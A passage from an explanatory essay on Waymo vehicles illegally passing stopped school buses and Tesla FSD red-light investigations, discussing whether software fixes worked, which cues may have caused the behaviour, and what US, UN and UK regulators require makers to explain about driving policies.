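The violations continued, and the Austin school district had confirmed 24 by 20 January 2026 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). One of them, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No",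 and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In a simple count, this is one more failure of the updated software, although a person made the decisive mistake. Still, the flashing lights and extended stop arms should have made the car's query unnecessary. Waymo also told The Independent that it had collected data with the Austin district on "various light patterns", so recognising the lights may have been a separate problem.

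In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, and it has not yet determined why. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

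### Whether the fix worked

The fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that cars passed 16 buses in the eight school weeks before a fix and 24 in the 16 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 2 to 1.5. If the cars also drove twice as many miles per week in the second period, the rate per mile fell by more than 60%. A district that starts checking its camera footage will also find more of the violations that occur.

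The citation count could also make the policy look better than it is. The first event that Waymo traced to the defect, on 22 September 2025, didn't lead to a citation, so a period without citations may still include violations. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of the time since March. Violations would also fall without any change in the policy if a company kept its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day, as the Austin district had asked Waymo to do.

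These counts don't include how many times a Waymo car met a school bus with its stop arm out, or how many red lights Teslas approached with FSD engaged. With those numbers, an investigator could calculate failure rates and apply the usual statistical bounds for rare events. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with FSD engaged, which helps, but the number of red lights can't be worked out from mileage alone because motorways have no traffic lights.

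### Which cue set off the behaviour

Videos of cars that stop for a school bus and then drive on fit several rules:

| Possible rule | Scene that would test it |
|---|---|
| The car treats the bus like a stop sign and goes after one stop | A bus with its arm out on an empty road, with the car well clear of the bus's path |
| The car follows others that pass the bus | The same scene with and without passing cars |
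| The car doesn't recognise the lights as active | The same scene with different light patterns |
| The car leaves when it calculates that it is blocking the bus | The same scene with the car beside the bus, then in front of it |

Waymo could run all of these scenes in a simulator or with real buses. An outsider has to wait for them to occur in traffic, where several possible causes will usually be present at once. In Atlanta, for instance, the car was close to the front of the bus and had already stopped once, so the first and last rules both fit.

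Even developers with access to the system can't always identify the cause of an incident quickly. In its June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo (2026) attributed one incident to a car giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. An engineer would fix the first fault by changing the planner's priorities and the second by improving detection.

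Incident records can still establish that a behaviour recurs in a situation people can name, such as red lights at one junction or school buses with their stop arms out. They can also uncover a rule that no test included. Waymo's engineers identified the conflict between yielding to a bus and not blocking it when they analysed an increase in such incidents.

### What regulators ask makers to explain

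US makers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA doesn't approve a driving policy before it goes on sale. It can demand explanations afterwards. In its letter for the Tesla investigation, NHTSA asks for a timeline of every crash that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes how the system classified the traffic signals, whether this conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The timeline could show whether a car misread a red light or read it correctly and planned to drive on anyway.

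The letter also asks for a "theory of operation", the causes of the alleged defect, and how far each update reduced it. These requests come close to a global explanation, but Tesla could answer them with a description of the software's components and some test results. The letter doesn't ask which rules the network has learned or how anyone checked them. Tesla may also request confidentiality for parts of its answer, so the public might never see the most useful ones.

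Elsewhere, makers need approval first. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires them to give the authorities a simple explanation of the system's functions and control strategies. The explanation describes the design, and a learned policy may behave differently. The draft of the UN's more general regulation on automated driving systems relies on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough), audits of the maker's safety management, driving tests and reports from vehicles in use.

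The central test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. Neither the Act nor the UN texts make approval depend on a list of the rules a network has learned.

A maker could include extracted rules in its safety case, with measurements of how well they match the network. It would have to repeat those measurements after each update. Waymo's feature for not blocking buses existed before August 2025 without making cars drive past stopped school buses. A change to a different part of the software was enough to make them do so.
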